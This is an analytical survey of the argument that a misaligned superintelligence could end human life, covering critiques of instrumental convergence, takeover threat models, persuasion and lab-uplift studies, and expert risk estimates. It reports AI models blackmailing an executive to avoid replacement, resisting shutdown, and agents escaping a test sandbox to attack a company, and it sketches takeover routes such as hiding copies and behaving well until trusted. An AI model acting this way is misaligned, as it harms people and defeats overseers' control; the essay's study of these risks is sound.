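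Turner also argued, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that an agent trained with rewards does not necessarily want reward. Training strengthens the kinds of thinking that came before a reward. If the agent has never earned a reward by thinking about how to seize the reward button, training has not strengthened that kind of thinking. A theorem about agents that maximize reward may therefore not describe the agents that training produces.

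In a later forum comment, Turner wrote that he had been "very wrong" to resist the criticism that thinking about optimal policies was misguided. He called this a serious error that had made his work much less useful, though he still thought the theorems showed something interesting. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), he found too little evidence that future language models would pose an existential risk without someone prompting them to carry out large-scale tasks. He remained concerned about people deliberately building agents and about states misusing AI.

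### What the critics accept and reject

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) first questions Bostrom's inference from what would be useful to an agent to what it will pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his goals, he observes, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and might fail. Likewise, an agent asked to bring a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to spend time improving its mind or hoarding resources first.

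Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If promoting a goal means making success more likely, we still need a baseline for comparison. For an agent trying to prove a theorem, buying more computers may make success more likely than doing nothing would, but less likely than starting work at once on the computers it already has.

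Gallow tests what agents would pursue by imagining a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. Sia may care about its own actions as well as their results, so it might not want to interrupt its calculations to conquer anyone. In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. It can be biased toward some choices when it has more than two options or when one choice leads to others.

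Gallow accepts three such biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance and acts that allow more choices later. In many decisions, it is also more likely to keep its desires than to change them. But he rejects the claim that random desires generally favour survival, better thinking, new technology or more resources.

Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to explain how Sia could be biased towards having more choices without being biased towards staying alive. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible later choices, so Sia is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Getting rid of people might also leave Sia with fewer choices, since other agents create many of the decisions we face.

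In an online discussion of an earlier draft, Gallow described two opposing biases. One makes Sia more likely to take early actions that bring power, because they lead to more possible plans, and the other makes Sia less likely to take them, because those plans are less predictable. He had no idea which bias would be stronger in a given decision.

Clark replies that his argument does not depend on random desires. If a goal takes time to achieve, switching the agent off too early makes success less likely, whatever other goals it might have had. But he concedes that no one can predict what the agent will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. Gallow's results refute the idea that rationality alone makes a superintelligence dangerous. They are less reassuring about the systems companies are likely to build. Companies want agents that achieve large, lasting results, and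 money and computers are more useful for those than for a random desire.

Tarsney accepts more of the thesis. On his definition, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for different outcomes. An agent that stays alive can usually do nothing and so produce whatever would have happened after its death, but it can also do other things. Agents with random goals are therefore more likely than not to choose survival over death when they give up nothing to survive. If extra money or computing power would improve an agent's chances of getting what it wanted, whatever that was, almost every agent with any preferences would choose it. Tarsney calls the first, weaker result strict convergence and the second absolute convergence.

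He rejects the idea that we can always say which of two positions gives an agent more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can give any one outcome a 25% probability, leaving each of the others at about 8%. An agent that likes nine of the outcomes prefers the first position, where it is certain to get one of them, because the second gives it only about a 92% chance. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. We can't predict which position an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

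Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis may predict little in a world like ours, where nobody can get everything and pursuing power is risky. It predicts more if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because almost any goal would then favour taking it, unless the agent already expects to do very well or would have to give up a great deal. The argument for extinction concerns an agent with such a chance, so Tarsney's result supports the fourth premise if the system can prevail.

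An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone. In one of Tarsney's examples, friends ordering a pizza together are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, so each has complete power over the pizza. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't give way.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power can help with many goals. But he denies that the leading arguments show that a wide range of agents are likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, as the case for catastrophe requires. He says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

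He argues that the theorem by Turner and colleagues cannot fill this gap. It shows at most that many goals favour avoiding shutdown, and an agent might want to keep running to save whales. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but their proof does not cover this.

One of Thorstad's objections replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. In each state it might only count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there, so developers could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. If we reply that an intelligent agent would see that counting sheep in a thousand places is much the same as shutting down, we admit that the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

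Thorstad also doubts that rearranging an agent's values shows what values it could easily have had. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes a possible person, but it doesn't show that he could easily have become that person. Likewise, a reasonably well-trained agent that accepts shutdown need not do so by luck.

These objections succeed against the use of the theorem as evidence that extinction is likely. They weaken the five-premise argument less, because it requires only that a superintelligence would seek total power if training left it without enough concern for people, not that a wide range of intelligent agents would. Such a system would lack the kind of reasons Thorstad gives for not robbing a bank. He replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green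 tea would be misaligned, but it might still find disempowering humanity unacceptable. The strength of the fourth premise therefore depends on how badly training has failed.

### How existing systems have behaved

Anthropic's June 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested 16 models from several companies in fictional workplaces. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to a company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

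Anthropic varied the scenario to find out what prompted the behaviour. Some models acted harmfully when they faced replacement, even if the company's aims did not conflict with their own. Others did so when there was a conflict but no threat to replace them. Both findings fit the idea that a system may protect itself or its goal as a means to an end. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

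Critics object that the test was contrived. The researchers had left the model few other ways to protect its goal and had made the affair easy to discover. The setup resembled a detective story, and a model trained on a great deal of fiction might have been continuing the plot. Anthropic acknowledged that the setting was artificial and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This difference makes it less likely that the models were only playing a role for their testers. However, a model's statements may not reflect what drives its behaviour, and neither figure measures how often a model would use blackmail in an ordinary office.

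In other tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down before they finished a task. But the instructions were ambiguous about whether finishing the task mattered more than allowing the shutdown, and that ambiguity may explain the behavior as well as a survival goal would.

An incident in July 2026 is harder to dismiss as staged, because it harmed a real company. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills on tasks that, by mistake, included some with no legitimate solution. The agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated with the research group Redwood Research, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

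METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in a podcast interview in September that the agents had also worked hard to get better internet access, often reasoning that it was a general capability that might help the group. She thought many of their actions reflected broad instrumental reasons like this more than any specific plan to cheat.

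This is good evidence that agents with a narrow aim can seek information and resources that nobody told them to get. It is weaker evidence that they desire power over people, because the agents were taking a hacking test and breaking into computers was close to their assigned work. Some agents gave up their own working environments to pass information to others. This fits the thesis if their survival would have served their goal less than helping the other agents did.

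## Whether a misaligned superintelligence could end human life

The fifth premise is that a misaligned superintelligence could achieve its goals despite human resistance, and that people might not survive if it did. These two claims need separate evidence, because a system might take control of the world and leave people alive, or kill many people in a failed attempt.

To prevail, the system would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough superiority over all its rivals, including governments, armies and other AI systems, to get its way even if they resist. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but even that probably didn't give it a decisive advantage, because it had few bombs and no realistic way to occupy the Soviet Union.

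A computer program has no body, so defenders of the argument have to explain where its power would come from. It could break into other computers, which control money, secrets and machinery. It could persuade or pay people to help it. It could invent technology that nobody else has. It could also run as thousands of copies. If the copies all had the same goal, they would have less reason to betray one another than human conspirators do. Each of these makes the others easier, since money buys computers and more computers run more copies. Swoboda and colleagues add that a system better than any trader at analysing economic data could earn money on the financial markets. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were a crude example of copies working together.

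### Whether people could foresee the method

In *Doomsday tech*, an AFP report published by Prothom Alo, Russell suggests that a superintelligence might use robots to spread a new disease or trick people into starting a nuclear war. He expects it could also find methods we don't understand. If you asked chimpanzees how humans could wipe them out, he says, "they probably wouldn't be able to give you all the right answers".

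Some critics find this argument too convenient. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in a CNN report carried by Scripps News that scientific claims must be possible to disprove, or they come to resemble religious ones. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, calls appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving" and wants a chain of physical evidence before anyone bases laws on them. Soares replies that the details don't matter, because the system he fears could start from almost nothing and develop weapons more advanced than ours.

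We might be unable to say how a superintelligence could end human life even if it could, so the lack of a convincing story is a poor reason to feel safe. But it isn't evidence that a method exists either, since we would be just as unable to name one if there were none. An amateur playing a chess grandmaster can predict that he will lose, though not which moves will beat him, because grandmasters have beaten thousands of amateurs from equal positions and under fixed rules. A superintelligence would have no such record, and it would start with far fewer resources than its opponents. Defenders of the argument therefore need other evidence that greater intelligence would bring enough power to end human life.

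Chimpanzees provide some evidence that a misaligned superintelligence could end human life. They are stronger than people, yet the survival of their species now depends on what people decide. But people had much the same brains 100,000 years ago, when they were no threat to chimpanzees as a species. They became a threat because of the tools, knowledge and institutions they have built up since.

### Whether intelligence brings power

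The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build on this point in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that people owe theirs mostly to technology. An AI system has power only to the extent that it can act on the world, and organizations are slow to adopt new technology where mistakes are dangerous. A system would have to prove itself reliable in less important decisions long before anyone trusted it with important ones, and a machine that took its instructions as literally as the paperclip maximizer would fail to do so.

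History partly supports the idea that a small force can overthrow a large state. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. But he depended on conditions he had not created. He could not have taken the city without tens of thousands of local allies who already hated the Aztecs, and smallpox had killed many of the defenders.

The trials Narayanan and Kapoor describe would catch a clumsy system more reliably than a deceptive one, which would behave well until it had the access it needed. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to shorten the trials. Anthropic already lets Claude write most of its code. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that intelligence is not the same as power, but a useful enough system may not have to seize access, because people will grant it.

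### The checkpoints argument

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct one reply as the checkpoints argument. According to this argument, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had built it, given up control of the resources it runs on, developed a fully automated economy, granted it access to weapons of mass destruction and failed to shut it down. People can intervene at each of these checkpoints, so they are able to prevent the catastrophe.

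Pinker said that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would have reason to preserve us as long as we supplied its energy and chips, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that if an AI tried to kill people, they would notice and turn the computers off. He has since called AI an existential risk, though mainly because of misuse.

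Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing. They argue that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion. It could hack its way to weapons, hide copies of itself in many places, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do enormous damage. They infer rather quickly that the system would succeed because it would be skilled, but even the best hacker needs a flaw to exploit.

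The point about dependence is also stronger than they allow. Computers need power stations, chip factories and people to maintain them, so a system that killed everyone today would soon stop working. Soares himself says the point of no return will come when robots can build power plants, factories and more robots. Nobody has such robots, and Scripps News notes that Musk has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling the Optimus robot to consumers. But this dependence protects people only until the economy can run without them. A system could wait and help automate the economy, which many companies want to do anyway.

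Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising. It requires people to recognize that they are about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to stop. Recognizing the danger is hard because new abilities have often surprised developers. Cooperation has a poor record. When an open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined. Prothom Alo reports that OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, but that Anthropic dropped a pledge that year to halt development if it could not control the risks, arguing that halting would let less cautious rivals dominate. The checkpoint works only if every company stops for as long as the danger lasts.

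The conclusion of the checkpoints argument is that people can prevent the catastrophe. Someone who fears extinction can agree, because the fifth premise requires only that people might fail to prevent it.

### What models can do in simulated networks

A system that could break into well-guarded networks would not need anyone to grant it access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures this ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to take over without human help. In May 2026, AISI reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. These were easy targets because the networks were small, the model started with some access already, and nobody was defending them. AISI had also noted in April that models faced no penalty for setting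 off alarms in its ranges.

AISI then spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The range had stronger security, and AISI had not planted a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, but in December AISI announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

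The test still left out much of what protects a real company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Automated security software guarded the network, but no security team was watching for intruders. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* adds that a set-up error gave both models more initial access than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, though the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Tests on real software and hardware gave more modest results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded 39% of the time on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither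 model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

These results seriously weaken the objection that an AI system would have only the access people chose to give it. They are much weaker evidence that a system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, because it would have to keep control of many networks at once while their owners tried to take them back, probably with AI systems of their own.

### Persuasion

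The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations in all. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

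The AI models moved opinion by about 13 percentage points more than the neutral chat did. Members of the public moved it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back after two long sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They then moved opinion by 9.7 points, still well short of the AI.

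The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinion moved better than the number of accurate claims did. A system that persuades by quickly producing plausible claims is formidable, but it does not have the power to make any person do whatever it wants.

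Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment is a mild test of this, because donating part of a pound is a much smaller step than giving someone access to a laboratory. They gave people a £1 bonus and a chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Conversations with an AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with under 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

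The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the shift in opinion caused by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, researchers could detect no effect on new donations after about four and a half months. Fading matters a great deal for winning elections but less for a takeover, which might depend on a single favour from one engineer. A system with many copies could approach thousands of people and need only a few to agree, so the average effect may understate the danger. The experiments do not show how the most persuadable people would respond to a request that could cost them their jobs. The models tested ranged from GPT-4o, first released in 2024, to early-2026 systems such as Claude Opus 4.6, and all are older than GPT-6 Astra.

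### Laboratory work

Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that clever software could easily produce a biological weapon. He compares the work to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece brings the whole model down. If the work were easier, he says, designing drugs would be easy too. Governments also control the supply of dangerous materials, and he credits those controls with keeping chemical weapons rare even though blueprints for them are already public.

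Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project says that people already ask AI systems which experiments to run, so a much smarter system might trick a researcher into making something deadly. Soares thinks such a system might not need a researcher if it could use an automated laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks resembling the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models, without the filters that block dangerous requests. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three central tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful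 than any single model.

AI may still have helped. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis that pooled them estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, so the trial was too small to give a clear result when few participants succeeded. The models were also from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the trial ended. By contrast, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's December 2025 release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, lists among the institute's main findings that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them.

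The trial is more directly relevant to misuse than to a takeover, because a superintelligence could look for skilled helpers instead of beginners. But it supports Xing's broader point that being able to answer questions about laboratory work well doesn't guarantee doing it well. Physical preparation also takes time, because faster thinking doesn't speed up cell growth, and people may notice the work while it is under way. The system's best protection would be to make the preparation look like ordinary research.

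### Why people might die

If a misaligned superintelligence did prevail, people might die as a side effect of its use of resources. Soares argues that if escaped AIs want to run more computers and have no reason to keep the planet habitable, "they just transform the world into a configuration that we cannot survive". People have driven many species to extinction this way, usually without wanting to harm them, by turning forests into farmland. Machines don't need breathable air or edible crops, so a system that cared about neither might run its factories in ways that destroyed both.

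The system might also kill people because they could try to switch it off or build a second superintelligence with different goals. This motive would be strongest while the outcome of the conflict was still in doubt. Once people could no longer resist, the system would have little reason to kill them for its own safety, but its demand for resources would keep growing as its industry expanded.

### The cost of sparing people

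Critics of the step from takeover to extinction point out that people need very little. The earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the sun's light, and a system that could build in space would have the rest. Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that such a system would not necessarily spare people just because it would give up so little by doing so. He compared it to a man with $170 billion, who doesn't give a stranger $77 even though that is about the same fraction of his wealth.

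The researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a misaligned system might care slightly about people, if only because it learned from human writing, just as some billionaires care enough about strangers to give them money. In 2023 he estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most people would die because of one, so he thought a takeover would have about an even chance of killing most people.

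How much the system must care about people to spare them depends on how much it would lose by doing so. Suppose it gives a weight of 1 to the share of resources it can use for its main goal, and a weight of *w* to human survival. It will spare people if *w* is greater than the share it has to give up. If it gives up only the sunlight that reaches the earth, any *w* above one part in two billion is enough. But if living people would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the whole project, the expected loss is about a thousandth of the total, and *w* has to be about two million times larger. Slight concern could therefore save people only if they are harmless, which gives the system a reason to disarm them thoroughly.

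A superintelligence's concern for people would also have to be of the right kind. A system trained to win approval might keep people alive in a state where they approved of everything, which few of us would call a good outcome.

### Whether it might trade

A system that cared nothing for people might still find them useful. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines one that wants zinc, which people own. If a government can punish theft, the system buys the zinc. If no government can, but people can flee to a rival superintelligence, it takes only a little of what they own, to keep them from leaving. Even with no rivals, it may prefer to tax people, because those who lose everything stop producing.

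In the last case, let *S* be what the system gets by taking everything once, *s* what it gets in each later period from a ruined population, and *T* what it gets in every period by taxing. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, measure its patience, so that a unit of zinc next period is worth δ units now. Thompson shows that the system does at least as well by taxing when

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, the machine taxes as long as δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a machine that can outlive any person to be patient enough to do this. He therefore warns that short-sighted systems, which some researchers favour because they seem less likely to seek power, could be more destructive.

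The result depends on *s* being small. If the system could clear people off the land, mine the zinc with its own machines and get 50 in each later period, no amount of patience would make it settle for a tax of 40. Thompson replies that even a machine better than people at everything gains by leaving dull work to them and saving its own effort for harder problems. But the land and energy that keep people alive have other uses. American farmers kept about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, because the money it took to feed a horse bought more work from a tractor. Trade is a good reason to expect people to survive the early years of a superintelligence, when they would still run most of the economy, but it becomes a weak reason once machines can do the same work for less than it costs to keep a person alive.

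### How hard it is to kill everyone

An AI that tried to kill every human might still fail. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They studied nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate damage to the climate. In each case they found that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about, but they could not rule it out.

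People are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. The RAND researchers thought that even a war fought with all existing nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000. They worried more about heating of the climate, which could leave people no refuge if it were severe enough. In every case, they thought the AI would need to aim for extinction, control the relevant physical systems, get help from people while hiding its purpose, and keep going after human society had collapsed.

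These findings are strong evidence against scenarios in which an AI kills everyone in a single attack. They are less reassuring about an AI that has already taken control. It could pursue survivors for decades, or make the planet uninhabitable through its own industry without intending to cause extinction. 800,000 people could rebuild only if the AI let them. If it never did, humanity would permanently lose its prospects, which counts as an existential catastrophe even if the species survived.

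### Losing control without a takeover

People could lose power to AI without a conflict. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can strike, refuse orders or rebel. If AI systems came to do most of this work more cheaply, those institutions could keep running while responding less and less to what people wanted.

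States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because a government that doesn't depend on its citizens' work for income has less reason to educate them or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the losses to reinforce one another. As people's share of income fell, they would lose political influence, which would make it harder for them to pass laws protecting their income. No single system would have to plan this, seek a decisive strategic advantage or even disobey its users. Extinction could still follow if institutions no longer needed people and let machines outbid them for land and energy.

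Owning shares in the machines might slow the process, because it would give people an income without working. Voters could also tax the machines' owners and keep important decisions in human hands. These protections depend on laws that governments would have to keep enforcing after they no longer needed most of their citizens. The checkpoints argument is stronger here than against a hostile superintelligence, since people would have years to object and no cleverer opponent trying to stop them. But a company that kept people in jobs that machines did better would lose business to one that used machines, and a country that held back would worry about its rivals.

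## How probable the conclusion is, and what follows from it

One way to estimate the probability of the conclusion is to assign each premise a probability and multiply these together. Carlsmith (2021) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for six premises about the years up to 2070, estimating each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. The systems he considers must outperform the best people at some work that brings power, such as science or persuasion, make plans, and understand how power over people would help those plans, but they need not be superintelligent. His conclusion covers any permanent loss of human power, whether or not humans go extinct.

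| Premise (by 2070, given those above it) | Carlsmith's figure | All premises so far | The same, with both 40% figures raised to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to release | 40% | 21% | 36% |
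| Some released systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 24% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 17% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 16% |

Carlsmith's total depends most on the two 40% figures, which cover how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could contain unsafe ones, because these have the most room to rise. Raising both to 70% triples the total, from about 5% to about 16%. Raising the figure for whether the technology arrives from 65% to 95%, as someone might after the progress of the past five years, lifts the total only to about 7.5%.

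Carlsmith called his estimate unstable. When he tried low and high figures for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Critics of this method, including Yudkowsky, think that multiplying the probabilities of many stages biases the answer downward. People hesitate to give any claim a very high probability. If nobody will go above 90%, an argument split into twenty steps can't be given more than about 12%, however good each step is. People also struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. To judge whether humanity would lose power for good, a reader of Carlsmith's table has to picture a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who pictures today's world instead will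 probably choose too low a figure. Catastrophe might also happen even if one of the premises is false, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for that.

He discusses these problems himself, and as a partial check he cut the argument to three premises. He gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%, though he admits he was already used to thinking in six premises. Using fewer premises can also make the estimate too high, by hiding how many separate things have to happen. Using many premises does bias the estimate downward, but nobody knows by how much, so the bias can't justify any particular higher number.

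### Estimates since 2022

The research group AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks them how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the group's latest survey, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at five leading conferences or in one journal, and analysed 1,580 replies. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

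For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The experts answered once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, which leaves AI as a capable assistant, and once assuming rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. In a 2022 tournament, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters to estimate the risk of human extinction. The two groups debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither persuaded the other much.

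Several well-known researchers also gave figures in 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10% in the same month. Alex Turner, whose theorem about power appears above, gave a much higher figure at a conference in India (NDTV Profit, 2026).

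| Who | When | Outcome | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2022 and 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power | No date | Median 5% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of power | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
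| Expert panel, slow AI progress | Mid-2026 | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | Median 2% |
| Expert panel, rapid AI progress | Mid-2026 | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | Median 10% |
| Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Within a decade | About 10% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Within a decade | More than 10% |
| Turner | 2026 | Extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilization | No date | About one in three |

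The table mixes estimates of several different things. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity need not be an existential catastrophe. An estimate of 10% within a decade is also far more alarming than 10% with no date. Turner's one in three covers more outcomes than Hinton's figure. Turner's estimate departs less from his 2024 criticisms than it may seem to, because he was already worried about people building agents.

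The expert panel's estimates depend heavily on the first premise. The median estimate for 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Panel members said this was because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

None of these figures is a measured frequency. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of millions of similar houses, but there are no records of civilizations that built a superintelligence. A weather forecaster can soon check whether it rains on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance. Superforecasters earned their reputations through similar checks, mostly on questions settled within a few years, and it is unclear how far their skill extends to an unprecedented event. Hinton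 said of his own estimate that "nobody knows how to estimate it", and Turner called his an intuition, not the output of a model.

Survey estimates like these depend on who replies and how the questions are worded. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports a median of 5% for extinction from AI in general but 10% for an existential catastrophe caused by people failing to control AI, even though the narrower event can't be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, and AI Impacts suggests that the median lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a small change in who replies can double a median. The rise from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024 may therefore reflect a smaller change of opinion than it appears to. Wording also changed the answers in the 2024 survey, where researchers gave a 50% chance that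 machines could do every task by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2098.

About nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read an earlier survey and declined to take part. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics did the same, the published figures are too high. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust its method is. The figures could also be too low, because the survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, some of whom are very worried. The surveys are good evidence that concern extends well beyond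 a fringe of the field, but poor evidence about whether the true figure is nearer 2% or 20%.

### How well the experts know the argument

Expert opinion is worth more if the experts know the reasoning they are judging. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 replies. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field writes in the abstract that just 21% had heard of it, but the paper's results show that 37% knew at least a little about it.

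Of the people who knew the idea, 29% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

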